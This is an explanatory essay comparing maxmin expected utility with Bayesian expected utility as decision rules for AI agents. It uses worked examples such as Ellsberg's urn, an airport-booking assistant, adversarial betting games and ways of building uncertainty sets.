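# Should advanced AI agents decide by maxmin over plausible world models?

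## The decision problem: many plausible models, one action

Maxmin expected utility is a rule for choosing an action when the probabilities of its possible results are unknown. The agent keeps a set of hypotheses about how the world works, calculates each available action's expected value under every hypothesis, and takes the action whose lowest value is highest. The main rival is Bayesian expected utility, under which the agent gives each hypothesis a weight and takes the action with the highest weighted average value. The two rules often pick the same action, but they can differ when an action does well under most hypotheses and badly under one that the agent cannot rule out. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have argued over such cases since the middle of the twentieth century, and AI researchers now debate them for agents that must act in environments their designers cannot fully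 describe.

### An agent and its world-models

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) sets out the vocabulary that most of this work shares. At each step, an agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's history is everything that has happened so far. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does after any history. A world-model is a hypothesis that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the history and the action just taken. Utility is whatever quantity the agent tries to make large; in Cohen and Hutter's setting, it is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A policy and a world-model together determine the probability of every possible future, and therefore the policy's expected utility in that world-model. This expected utility is the policy's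 value, written $V_\nu^\pi$ for policy $\pi$ and world-model $\nu$.

Suppose an AI assistant books a traveller's journeys to the airport. It can order a taxi or buy a train ticket, and utility is 1 if the traveller catches the flight and 0 otherwise. The assistant has two world-models. In one, the motorway is usually clear and a taxi arrives in time with probability 0.98. In the other, long roadworks have begun and the probability is 0.60. The train arrives in time with probability 0.90 in both.

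A Bayesian assistant starts with a prior, which is a set of weights that sum to one, such as 0.9 on the clear road and 0.1 on the roadworks. After each journey, it multiplies each weight by the probability of the observed result under that world-model, then rescales the weights to sum to one again. This is Bayes' rule, and the new weights are the posterior. One late taxi raises the weight on roadworks from 0.10 to about 0.69, because the probability of lateness was 0.40 with roadworks and only 0.02 without.

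### The two rules as formulas

The Bayesian rule is

$$\pi_{\text{Bayes}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\, V_\nu^\pi$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the collection of world-models that the agent considers and $w(\nu)$ is the current weight on each. With the prior above, the taxi scores 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.942 and the train scores 0.90, so the assistant orders a taxi. After the late arrival the taxi's score drops to about 0.72, and the assistant switches to the train.

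An agent can do the same averaging a step earlier, by blending its world-models into one. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write that an agent's belief distribution is usually a Bayesian mixture, meaning a weighted sum of environments. So a Bayesian agent with a thousand world-models chooses exactly as it would with only the blended model.

Maxmin has no such blend:

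$$\pi_{\text{maxmin}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{U}} V_\nu^\pi$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the uncertainty set, the world-models or probability distributions that the agent treats as plausible. The inner minimum is the policy's worst-case value, which some authors call its lower expectation. The formula contains no weights: a world-model is either in the set or out of it. (Weights can still help to decide membership. Cohen and Hutter's agent fills its set with the models that have the largest posterior weights, and then ignores those weights when it ranks policies.)

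With both world models in the set, the taxi has a worst-case value of 0.60 and the train 0.90, so a maxmin assistant takes the train. A Bayesian assistant would agree only if it gave the roadworks a probability above about 0.21. The wisdom of the maxmin choice therefore depends on whether the assistant has good grounds for a lower probability. If it does, and the road is clear, the maxmin assistant gives up eight percentage points of reliability on every trip and gains nothing in return.

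The set can also consist of plain probability distributions over what might happen. Kovach (2015), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, imagines a saver who consults three experts about whether the economy will grow, stay level or shrink. Their probabilities, in that order, are (7/12, 1/3, 1/12), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and (1/12, 1/3, 7/12). Suppose an investment pays 12 if the economy grows, 6 if it stays level and nothing if it shrinks. Its expected payoff is 9 under the first expert's probabilities, 6 under the second's and 3 under the third's. If utility is proportional to money, a maxmin saver values the investment at 3 and would rather have a sure 5. A Bayesian who gives the experts equal weight values it at 6 and invests.

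Any blend of the three forecasts gives an expected payoff between 3 and 9, so adding all the blends to the set does not change the worst case. Theorists therefore usually work with a set that contains every blend of its members (it is convex) and its own boundary (it is closed), called a credal set. To remain a maxmin chooser, the saver must not settle on one of the blends. As Kovach notes, somebody who reduces all the distributions to one is indistinguishable from an ordinary Bayesian.

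### Risk, ambiguity and Ellsberg's urn

The economist Frank Knight distinguished uncertainty that people can measure with numerical probabilities, such as the throw of a fair die, from uncertainty that they cannot. He called the first kind risk. Sceptics replied that the distinction makes no difference to behaviour, because people have to act in either case and their bets reveal how likely they think each event is. Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) described choices for which this reply fails. Ellsberg considered a person's information more ambiguous when it is scanty, unreliable or conflicting. His examples included the results of research and development and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent.

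An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in a proportion you don't know. Before drawing one ball at random, you choose between a bet on red and a bet on black, and then between a bet on red or yellow and a bet on black or yellow. A winning bet pays $100 and a losing one pays nothing.

| Bet | Lowest probability of winning | Highest probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
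| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Ellsberg found that people very often prefer red to black, and also prefer black or yellow to red or yellow. No single probability distribution fits this pair of choices. There are only two prizes, so one can set the utility of $100 to 1 and that of nothing to 0, and the expected utility of a bet is then just the probability of winning it. Preferring red to black requires

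$$P(\text{red}) > P(\text{black}).$$

Preferring black or yellow to red or yellow requires

$$P(\text{black}) + P(\text{yellow}) > P(\text{red}) + P(\text{yellow}),$$

and once the yellow term cancels, black must be likelier than red. A dislike of financial risk cannot rescue the Bayesian account either, since the contradiction holds for any two prizes of unequal worth. A Bayesian who thinks black and yellow equally likely is indifferent within each pair.

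Maxmin produces the common choices. The urn's description fixes the probability of red at 1/3 and allows any probability of black from 0 to 2/3. If the uncertainty set contains all of these distributions, the worst-case values are those in the middle column of the table. Red beats black by 1/3 to 0, and black or yellow beats red or yellow by 2/3 to 1/3. A narrower set produces the same two preferences as long as it allows the probability of black to be a little below 1/3 and also a little above it.

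The worst distribution for the bet on black is the one with no black balls, and the worst for the bet on red or yellow is the one with no yellow balls. A maxmin agent evaluates each bet under the distribution in the set that is least favourable to that bet, without believing in either of these distributions. Because the least favourable distribution changes from bet to bet, no single pessimistic forecast could reproduce the agent's choices.

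It is unclear how much the urn shows about rational choice. Ellsberg said he gathered his answers "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions", though Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, reports that later experiments confirmed the general tendency to prefer known odds. But Hill also notes that in a version with two urns, one of known and one of unknown composition, people lean towards the unknown urn when there are ten possible colours instead of two. Ellsberg put most weight on what people did after reflection. Several sophisticated respondents kept to their choices when he showed them the conflict, including Leonard Savage, whose own axioms for rational preference imply that a person acts on a single probability distribution.

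### The worst distribution and the worst outcome

An older, cruder rule is also called maxmin. It compares actions only by their worst possible outcomes, without using probabilities. Ellsberg pointed out that this rule cannot explain the urn choices, because all four bets have the same worst outcome, winning nothing.

Maximizing the worst expected utility can lead to a different action than maximizing the worst outcome. Suppose the travel assistant can also cancel the trip, for a sure utility of 0.05. Taxis and trains can both arrive late, so each has a worst outcome of 0, and an assistant that looks only at worst outcomes cancels. A maxmin expected utility assistant buys the train ticket, whose expected utility is 0.90 in every world-model it holds. It averages over traffic, weather and breakdowns within each world-model, but not across world-models.

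The two rules agree at one extreme. As *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) explains, a credal set with a single member is the ordinary expected-utility case, and a credal set that contains every possible distribution represents complete ignorance. Under complete ignorance, the set includes a distribution that puts all its probability on an action's worst outcome, so the action's worst-case expected value equals the utility of that outcome. Most real cases fall between these extremes. If a coin's probability of heads lies somewhere from 0.28 to 0.7, a bet that pays 1 on heads has a worst-case expected value of 0.28 and a bet that pays 1 on tails has 0.30, although either bet can lose. Similarly, a maxmin agent can drive to work even though any drive might end in a fatal crash, provided that every world-model in its set makes crashes rare, but it will stay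 at home if somebody adds a model in which a crash is nearly certain.

### Where the rule came from

The rule began in statistics. A 1939 paper by the mathematician Abraham Wald treated testing hypotheses and estimating quantities as special cases of one "statistical decision problem". According to MacTutor's *Abraham Wald*, the paper also defined both Bayes and minimax decision rules. A minimax rule makes the largest expected loss as small as possible, which is equivalent to maxmin if losses are counted as negative utility. In 1950 Wald called a minimax solution reasonable, in general, when a prior distribution does not exist or the experimenter does not know it.

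Wald's uncertainty set came from the statistical problem and held the distributions that might have generated the data. In a 1986 working paper, *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (published as an article in 1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that the set could instead come from a person's preferences, if those preferences obey certain axioms. Their motivating case was again Ellsberg's. They suggested that someone facing an urn of unknown composition has too little information to form a prior, and so considers a set of priors and judges each bet by its lowest expected utility.

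Similar rules developed under other names. Hill lists Γ-maximin in robust statistics and a 1982 proposal by the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin. Since 2005, researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, have computed policies that do well against the least favourable member of a set of possible transition probabilities. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy attached a credal set to each option in a repeated choice and treated the problem as a game in which the agent picks an option and an adversary picks a distribution from that option's set.

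### Why the question arises for AI agents

Guarantees for Bayesian learning agents usually assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. To see what can happen without it, suppose an agent predicts coin flips on the assumption that they are independent and the coin has a fixed bias, with every bias equally likely at the start. The actual sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After seven flips, five of them heads, the agent forecasts heads with probability 2/3, but the next eight flips are tails. It then forecasts heads with probability 0.35, but the next sixteen flips are heads. The agent's estimate of the bias keeps swinging, even as more data makes the agent surer of it.

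The Bayesian agent is right for roughly the last two-thirds of each long run, so it would come out ahead if it bet at even odds on every flip. But an opponent who knows the pattern and offers an even bet only at the start of each new run would beat it every time. A maxmin agent whose set of models allows any probability of heads on each flip declines all these bets. It loses nothing to the opponent, but it also earns nothing on the many flips the Bayesian would have called correctly.

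Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, argue that realizability is implausible for agents in open-ended deployment. The world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex, so no hypothesis class a computer could handle contains a complete description of it. Some of those systems also respond to the agent's policy. For example, human drivers learn to anticipate an autonomous car's actions, and users adapt to a recommendation system. Aryal and colleagues build on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents in which each hypothesis is a set of distributions and the agent evaluates each set by its worst case.

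A Bayesian can respond by considering more hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter observe that a class containing every semicomputable world-model (roughly, every one whose probabilities a program could approximate from below) would be large enough to make realizability a harmless assumption, but they cannot promise that anyone could compute the posterior. Maxmin doesn't avoid the problem either. A policy's worst-case value is a guaranteed floor if the true environment is in the uncertainty set or is a blend of its members. Otherwise the policy may do worse, and Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent also assumes that its model class contains the true environment. But a set, unlike a list of exact hypotheses, can cover the truth without describing it in detail, as the coin-flipping agent's set covered a pattern that the agent never worked out.

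Anyone who builds an advanced AI agent for such environments therefore has to decide whether it should choose actions by their worst-case value or by a weighted average across models. If the agent uses worst-case value, the builder also has to decide which models to include and which of the agent's decisions the rule should cover.

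## Deciding whether one probability distribution is enough

The builder first has to decide whether the agent should be Bayesian at all. The case against it rests on what can happen when none of the agent's world models is right.

### When every hypothesis is wrong

A prior has a "grain of truth" if it gives the true hypothesis some positive weight, however small. Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), an introduction to infra-Bayesianism, cites a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins showing that an agent with such a prior eventually makes predictions close to the true probabilities, as long as it keeps to one policy. Without a grain of truth there is no such guarantee, but the harm varies widely.

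The coin that lands in runs of doubling length is Gelb's example. The agent that assumes a fixed bias makes its forecasts by Laplace's rule of succession. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips,

$$P(\text{next flip is heads}) = \frac{h+1}{n+2}.$$

If the coin actually alternates between heads and tails, this forecast settles at 1/2. The agent is wrong about the mechanism, but it has found the best approximation its hypotheses allow. If the runs of heads and tails instead keep doubling in length, the forecast keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3.

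Averaging is not necessarily to blame for this. Suppose the agent instead estimates how often a flip differs from the one before. Ten runs make 1,023 flips with only nine changes, so Laplace's rule then gives a change on the next flip a probability of about 1%. This agent forecasts every flip correctly except the first of each run. Choosing a better parameter removes nearly all the errors, but an opponent who bets only on the first flip of each run still wins every time, so misspecification is most dangerous when something in the environment can seek out the agent's mistakes.

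### A questioner who foresees the answers

Gelb's second example has an opponent of this kind. Two yes-no questions each have an even chance of the answer yes, independently of each other. A questioner picks one and puts it to the agent, who can bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. The questioner knows both answers and can predict how the agent would respond to each question.

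A Bayesian agent that thinks the choice of question is irrelevant expects 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05 a round, so it bets. But it has only a 1/4 chance of being right about both questions. The rest of the time there is at least one question it would get wrong, and the questioner asks that one. Its real expectation is

$$0.25 \times 1.10 - 0.75 \times 1 = -0.475.$$

Gelb calls this a Dutch book, a series of bets that look fair in advance and together guarantee a loss. But the agent still wins a quarter of the rounds, so the loss is certain only in the long run.

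The maxmin agent's credal set contains every way the questioner might select a question. For any pair of answers the agent plans to give, the set includes a distribution under which the questioner asks a question the agent will get wrong whenever at least one of the planned answers is wrong. The worst-case value of betting is therefore −0.475. Declining is worth zero under every distribution, so the agent declines.

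This result depends on the questioner being able to predict the agent's answers. Suppose the agent can toss a private coin and say yes on heads and no on tails. It is then right half the time on either question, under every distribution in the set. The worst-case value of betting rises to +0.05, so a maxmin agent takes the bet. It needs to decline only if the questioner can also predict the coin toss, which is possible if the questioner has a copy of the agent's code and its random seed.

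### Adding the predictor to the prior

A Bayesian agent can instead assign some probability $q$ to the hypothesis that the questioner predicts errors. Without a private coin, a bet is worth $0.05 - 0.525q$, so the agent bets as long as $q$ is below about 0.095. Suppose $q$ starts at 0.01. Each loss multiplies the odds of a predictor by 1.5, and each win halves them. Against a predictor, the agent stops betting after roughly twenty rounds on average, having lost about $9. If the questioner picks at random, the agent has less than a one in ten chance of ever stopping. Otherwise it earns an average of five cents a round indefinitely, which a maxmin agent that declines the bets never gets.

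On those numbers the repair costs little. It costs much more if the questioner differs slightly from the one the designer imagined. Suppose the questioner plays fair for a thousand rounds and then starts predicting. The Bayesian earns about $50 in the fair rounds, but the probability it assigns to facing a predictor falls almost to zero. It then needs about 1,100 more rounds, and loses roughly $530, before that probability is high enough for it to stop. A hypothesis about questioners who change their behaviour would fix this too, if somebody had thought to include it.

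The maxmin agent also depends on its designer's foresight. If its set had contained only distributions in which the questioner picks at random, it would have bet and lost just as the Bayesian did. Its advantage is that "any way of selecting the question" is a short description that covers predictors whether or not they change their behaviour.

Gelb raises another problem. The Bayesian normally assumes that its answer doesn't affect the truth. To represent the predictor with a world model that depends only on the history and the latest action, it must instead assume that saying yes makes the true answer more likely to be no. This assumption forecasts wins and losses accurately but could be a terrible guide to other decisions. For example, if the question were whether a pump will fail tonight, the agent might conclude that it can protect the pump by betting on failure. A model in which the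 questioner responds to the agent's whole policy avoids this mistake, but it has to describe the agent itself.

Kosoy argued in an interview on the AXRP podcast (2021) that an agent cannot have a complete description of itself. An agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so each must be computationally simpler than the agent, and the agent is therefore too complex to fit into its own hypothesis space. Gelb applies this to prediction, arguing that if the questioner has a perfect model of the agent, the agent cannot have a perfect model of the questioner, because that model would contain a perfect model of the agent.

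How much this matters depends on whether the agent needs an exact model. A commenter on Gelb's essay described a case where it doesn't, in which a learner must find out whether an unknown function returns the size of a graph's largest fully connected group of points or of its largest group with no connections. Both quantities are infeasible to compute for large graphs in general, but the learner can identify the function by submitting a graph in which every pair of the $n$ points is connected. The first function returns $n$ and the second returns 1. Another commenter replied that such cases are contrived, and that no practical, learnable class of hypotheses will contain an exact description of the universe. That seems right about the universe, but in the betting game the useful hypothesis is only that the agent's answers will be correct a quarter of the time, which takes one line to write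 down however complicated the questioner is.

### The axioms behind a set of priors

An agent that abandons the Bayesian rule also gives up one of the rule's main attractions, which is that it can be derived from simple conditions on preference. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem provides a substitute derivation. In their framework, people choose between acts, and an act assigns a lottery with known odds to every possible state of the world. Acts can be mixed. In a half-and-half mixture of $f$ and $g$, a fair coin determines which act's lottery the person receives in whatever state occurs.

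Bayesians also accept four of Gilboa and Schmeidler's six axioms. First, the person can rank any two acts, and the ranking is transitive. Second, preferences are continuous, meaning that if $f$ is better than $g$ and $g$ is better than $h$, then some mixture of $f$ and $h$ is better than $g$ and some other mixture is worse. Third, if one act's result is at least as good as another's in every state, then that act is at least as good overall. Fourth, the person prefers some act to another.

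The remaining two axioms give the theory its character:

- **Certainty-independence.** If $f$ is better than $g$, then mixing each of them in the same proportion with a constant act, one that gives the same lottery in every state, leaves the ranking unchanged. The converse also holds.
- **Uncertainty aversion.** If the person is indifferent between $f$ and $g$, any mixture of the two is at least as good as either.

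Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a utility function $u$ and a closed, convex set $C$ of probability distributions such that the person ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over $C$. The preferences determine $C$ uniquely. A Bayesian also satisfies all six axioms, and in that case $C$ contains a single distribution.

The formula makes clear why the constant act is special. If it has utility $c$, then

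$$\min_{P \in C}\big[\alpha\, E_P u(f) + (1-\alpha)c\big] = \alpha \min_{P \in C} E_P u(f) + (1-\alpha)c.$$

The constant adds the same amount under every distribution, so the worst distribution for $f$ stays the worst. Mixing in an uncertain act can change which distribution is worst. For example, if an urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportion, a $100 bet on red and a $100 bet on black may each have a worst-case probability of winning of zero. Choosing between the bets by tossing a fair coin makes the probability of winning exactly 1/2, whatever the urn contains. A maxmin agent will therefore pay to use the coin toss as a hedge.

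A Bayesian who is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black will not pay anything to mix the two bets, because the standard independence axiom requires the ranking of two acts to stay the same when both are mixed with any third act, constant or not. Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken this axiom, which they treat as the counterpart of Savage's sure-thing principle. *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (2015) explains that principle as the requirement that outcomes which occur whichever action one takes should not affect one's preferences. Most people violate it when choosing between bets on Ellsberg's three-colour urn. Within each pair of bets, a yellow ball pays the same either way, yet changing that shared payment reverses their choice.

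Gilboa and Schmeidler defend the weaker axiom because they think people can picture a mixture with a constant act more easily than one with an arbitrary act, and because full independence, they object, ignores hedging. This is enough to show that a maxmin agent can have orderly preferences. It does not ensure that the set $C$ is sensible, just as Savage's axioms do not rule out a silly prior.

### Perry and Caul

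The AI safety researcher Nate Soares has argued that maxmin's apparent advantages are either already available to a Bayesian or not worth having. He considers a coin whose probability of heads lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. One bet costs 50 cents and pays $1.10 on heads, and the other does the same on tails. Each has a worst-case expected value of 0.4 × $1.10 − $0.50, a loss of six cents, so a maxmin agent refuses either bet by itself. No single probability of heads would justify both refusals. The agent accepts the two bets together, since they cost $1 and pay $1.10 for certain.

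Soares then describes two Bayesians who would still behave like this. Perry is certain that a hostile nature picks the coin's weighting after Perry picks a bet. Caul thinks that every permitted weighting exists in some part of the world, with a copy of Caul facing each one, and cares only about the copy with the worst odds. Both maximize expected utility. Soares considers the odd things they have to believe or value a reason to reject the rule they imitate.

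Maxmin gives some odd results. Suppose one tennis player would beat another 99 times out of 100, but you don't know which is the stronger. A bookmaker offers two-to-one odds on whichever player you name. A Bayesian who thinks each player is equally likely to be the stronger expects to make 50 cents on each dollar staked. Perry refuses the bet because it assumes that the player it names will turn out to be the weaker one. It refuses even if the match was played yesterday. If the match is over and Perry's probability that a given player won is "either 0 or 1", it will refuse the bet even at a billion to one.

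In another of Soares's cases, an agent faces one of two boxes, each with two drawers, and doesn't know which box it is. Drawer B holds $2 in the worse box and $10 in the better one. Drawer A holds a gamble that loses $1,000 ninety-nine times out of a hundred, but its rare prize is so large that the gamble averages more than $2 in the worse box. The maxmin agent chooses drawer A because it has the higher average in the worse box, and so accepts a 99% chance of losing $1,000. Soares concludes that caution about losses belongs in the utility function, where a Bayesian can put it too.

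The drawers example is a good argument against using maxmin to prevent disasters. It does not favour the Bayesian rule in particular, since a Bayesian who was sure of facing the worse box would also open drawer A. Soares also objects that Perry remains certain that nature is hostile, however much evidence there is that it is friendly. This criticism is fair for an agent whose uncertainty set never shrinks, but much less fair for one that drops world-models as they fail.

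The argument from strangeness seems weaker. Perry makes the same choices as a maxmin agent, but the maxmin agent may have different reasons for them. An engineer who designs a bridge for the heaviest legal lorry doesn't think that every lorry weighs that much. If a Bayesian's beliefs or values are allowed to depend on its own choice, one can construct a Bayesian to match almost any behaviour, so it isn't surprising that some of them look mad.

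Perry is also a poor model of a maxmin agent that can randomize. Such an agent can toss a coin to decide which tennis player to name, so it expects 50 cents on the dollar whoever is stronger, and it accepts the bet, even on yesterday's match. Perry would still refuse, because Perry thinks nature moves after the coin lands.

### Least favourable priors

The coin toss brings the maxmin agent to a bet that a Bayesian with even weights would also accept, and this agreement is no accident. If the set of world-models is finite and the agent may randomize over its policies, the minimax theorem gives

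$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\nu} V_\nu^\pi = \min_{w} \max_{\pi} \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\, V_\nu^\pi.$$

On the left, the agent commits to a policy and then faces the model that is worst for that policy. On the right, an adversary first announces a prior $w$, and the agent replies with the best Bayesian policy for it. A prior is called least favourable if it minimises the value the agent can achieve.

A maxmin policy must be Bayes-optimal for a least favourable prior. Let $v$ be the common value of the two sides. The maxmin policy achieves at least $v$ in every world-model, so it averages at least $v$ under that prior. No policy averages more than $v$ under that prior, so the maxmin policy averages exactly $v$ and is Bayes-optimal.

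*Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2022) gives a variant of one of Ellsberg's examples. One urn has 49 white balls and 51 black. Another has 100 balls, black or white in unknown proportion. You can bet on drawing white from the known urn, white from the unknown urn, or black from the unknown urn. A maxmin agent restricted to these three bets chooses the known urn, which gives it a 0.49 chance of winning. No Bayesian would, since under any belief at least one of the other bets wins with probability 1/2 or more. But tossing a fair coin to choose between the two bets on the unknown urn wins with probability 1/2 whatever the urn contains. A maxmin agent that can toss a coin therefore does so, and its choice is optimal for a Bayesian who thinks black and white equally likely.

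Their main result extends this to agents that do not randomize. Suppose an asset will be worth either −1 or 1, the agent's probabilities for the higher value run from 1/4 to 3/4, and it can buy or sell one unit. If it sees the price first, a maxmin agent refuses to trade at any price between −1/2 and 1/2. Now suppose it must place an order that specifies what to do at every price before seeing one, and prices are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and carry no information about the asset. Keeping the same no-trade range earns 0.375 on average. Buying at every price below zero and selling at every price above it earns an average of 0.5, whichever value the asset turns out to have. The variation in price hedges against uncertainty about the asset's value, as a coin toss otherwise would. Greinecker and Kuzmics prove that, in their market setting, every order a maxmin agent would place is optimal for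 some single belief, which can be chosen from the agent's own credal set.

So when a maxmin agent chooses its whole policy in advance, it usually acts as some Bayesian would. (Whether it will still want to follow the policy once it sees the price is a separate problem.) There are technical exceptions. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2022), in *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis*, note that the theorem fails if the agent cannot randomize, and can fail with infinitely many models. In one counterexample, the agent and nature each name a fraction from the list 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the smaller fraction wins. Whoever moves second can win almost every time, however the other randomizes, so the two sides of the equation are not equal. They recover the equality in general only by allowing priors with infinitesimal probabilities.

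### What the complete class theorem leaves open

Bayesians often cite Wald's complete class theorem, a related result. Demski's *Complete Class* defends it as a better foundation for Bayesian decision theory than arguments about hypothetical bets. A policy is admissible if no other policy does at least as well in every world-model and better in at least one. In finite problems where the agent can randomize, every admissible policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior.

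Demski's example has two possible worlds and four actions. One action is inferior to all the others, which can have payoffs of (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1). None of these three beats another in both worlds, and the first has the best worst case. But the first is not optimal under any prior, and choosing between the other two by a fair coin toss averages 5.5 in each world. If such mixtures are allowed, the achievable payoffs form a convex region. At any admissible point, a straight line touches the region without cutting into it, and the line's slope gives a prior under which that point is optimal.

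This is an objection to an agent that would settle for (2, 2) when it could toss a coin, but not to maxmin over randomized policies, which would also choose the coin toss. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, points out that someone who follows Wald's approach, even using the minimax rule, may have preferences that conflict with expected utility and still always choose as an expected-utility maximizer would.

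When an agent cannot randomize, a decision rule can be admissible even if no belief makes it optimal. *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (2022) gives a problem with such rules. A maxmin agent with a full set of priors still avoids them and picks rules that win with probability at least 1/2 in every state.

The theorem also doesn't require the prior to be reasonable. Suppose a forecaster is penalized by squared error and always gives heads a probability of zero. This policy is admissible because no other forecast does as well if the coin never lands heads, but it is optimal only for someone certain of tails. The theorem applies even if the agent doesn't have the prior in mind or uses a different one in its next decision.

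Stronger claims are in dispute. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that no theorem shows that agents are liable to choose dominated strategies unless they can be represented as maximizing expected utility, though many in AI safety believe such theorems exist. In April 2026, *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* offered a theorem that reaches the Bayesian conclusion from a different premise, that the agent is stable when it reflects on its own way of choosing. But the theorem requires this stability in every situation where the agent could hand over to a successor, including situations it will never meet.

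### Is a least favourable prior a belief?

The prior that comes with a maxmin policy depends on the available options, so the agent may have to change its prior when the options change. If the agent could always keep the same prior, there would be little left to argue about.

In the earlier example of the assistant that books journeys to the airport, the motorway taxi is on time with probability 0.98 on a clear road and 0.60 with roadworks. Suppose the only alternative is a taxi by the coast road, which is on time with probability 0.70 when the motorway is clear and 0.95 when it has roadworks. The least favourable prior makes the two routes equally good, so it puts a weight of about 0.44 on roadworks. If the coast road improves and its 0.70 rises to 0.90, that weight drops to about 0.19, even though nobody has learned anything about the motorway.

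An assistant's belief about roadworks should respond to evidence about roadworks, and it should be the same belief when the assistant decides whether to warn other travellers. The least favourable prior meets neither requirement. It is better understood as after-the-fact proof that the chosen policy was not wasteful given the available options.

In Ellsberg's urn, people usually prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, and a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". Each choice is optimal for some belief about the black balls, but no single belief makes both strictly best. Suppose, however, that an agent must make both choices in advance and a fair coin will decide which one counts. The usual pair of choices then wins with probability 1/2 whatever the urn contains, and so does the opposite pair, so a maxmin agent that plans ahead is indifferent between them. It has the strict preferences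 that no Bayesian could share only when it treats the two choices as separate problems.

A builder's choice between maxmin and a single prior depends largely on how the agent will make its decisions. If the agent can plan for all of them at once and randomize, maxmin over a finite set of models mostly amounts to using a prior determined by the available options. A Bayesian agent with reasonable evidence about the road then has good grounds to prefer its own prior. If the decisions arrive one at a time, or the agent cannot hide its coin flips from an opponent, maxmin and the Bayesian rule can recommend different actions, as they did in the questioner's game.

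## Choosing which models go into the set

Maxmin can't rank actions until someone has chosen the uncertainty set, and the formula doesn't specify how to choose it. Depending on the set, maxmin can behave like ordinary expected utility or rank actions only by their worst possible outcomes, so a builder who is free to choose any set can produce almost any degree of caution.

Hill discusses the most cautious choice of set. If a person knows nothing about the mix of black and white balls in an urn, this set contains every probability of black from 0 to 1. A bet on black then has a worst-case value of 0, so the person would rather bet on black from an urn with one black ball and 99 white ones, where the bet is worth 0.01. If the set runs only from 0.4 to 0.6, the bet on the unknown urn is worth 0.4, and the person prefers it. But nothing the person knows about the urn supports the narrower range.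 It might reflect a hunch that the colours are roughly balanced or a greater willingness to bear uncertainty, and the person's choices would be the same either way.

This is awkward when one group supplies the facts and another supplies the values, as Hill notes of climate policy. If the range of models scientists give the government also reflects how much uncertainty the scientists are willing to bear, they have already made part of the government's decision.

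Builders mostly choose the set in one of four ways. They take the most probable models, include every model within some distance of one trusted model, include every model that satisfies some known constraints, or use hypotheses that each describe only part of the world.

### The most probable models

Sort the models by posterior weight, with the largest first, and add them to the set until their total weight exceeds a threshold $\beta$:

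$$\mathcal{U}_\beta = \{\nu_1, \dots, \nu_k\}, \qquad k = \min\Big\{ j : \sum_{i=1}^{j} w(\nu_i) > \beta \Big\}.$$

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent adds models to its set in order of weight, heaviest first, until their combined weight exceeds $\beta$. If the true model is in the class and the weights are well calibrated, the set contains the true model with probability above $\beta$, and whenever it does, the worst-case value is a lower bound on the true value. The set also tends to shrink as evidence accumulates, because models that predict poorly lose weight.

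Suppose an agent has five models and must choose between a bold action and a cautious one. The bold action is better in every model except the fourth, where it causes a catastrophe.

| Model | Posterior weight | Running total | Value of bold action | Value of cautious action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
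| 4 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

If the total has to exceed 0.90, the agent stops after three models. The bold action's worst-case value is then 0.90, so the agent takes it. If the total has to exceed 0.95, three models are not quite enough, so the agent adds the fourth. The bold action's worst-case value drops to 0, and the agent switches to the cautious action although it has learned nothing new about the danger.

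The threshold also takes no account of how bad the catastrophe is. Suppose the bold action is worth −10 instead of 0 in the fourth model. Its average value falls from 0.864 to 0.464, so a Bayesian now prefers the cautious action. The maxmin agent with a threshold of 0.90 still takes the bold one, and would even if the value were minus a million. With a set like this, maxmin can be more reckless than averaging, despite its reputation for pessimism.

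A subtler failure comes from how the builder divides up the hypotheses. If the first model is split into twenty almost identical variants with a weight of 0.03 each, the catastrophic model, with 0.04, moves up to third in the order, and a threshold of 0.90 now includes it. The Bayesian average barely changes. A builder who uses this method should therefore group near-duplicates before sorting, and must then decide what counts as a duplicate.

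### A ball around a reference model

Often the builder has one model that is better than the rest, such as a simulator or a fitted predictor, and suspects that it is slightly wrong. The set can then contain every distribution $p$ within some distance $\eta$ of the reference model $q$:

$$\mathcal{U}_\eta = \{\, p : D(p, q) \le \eta \,\}.$$

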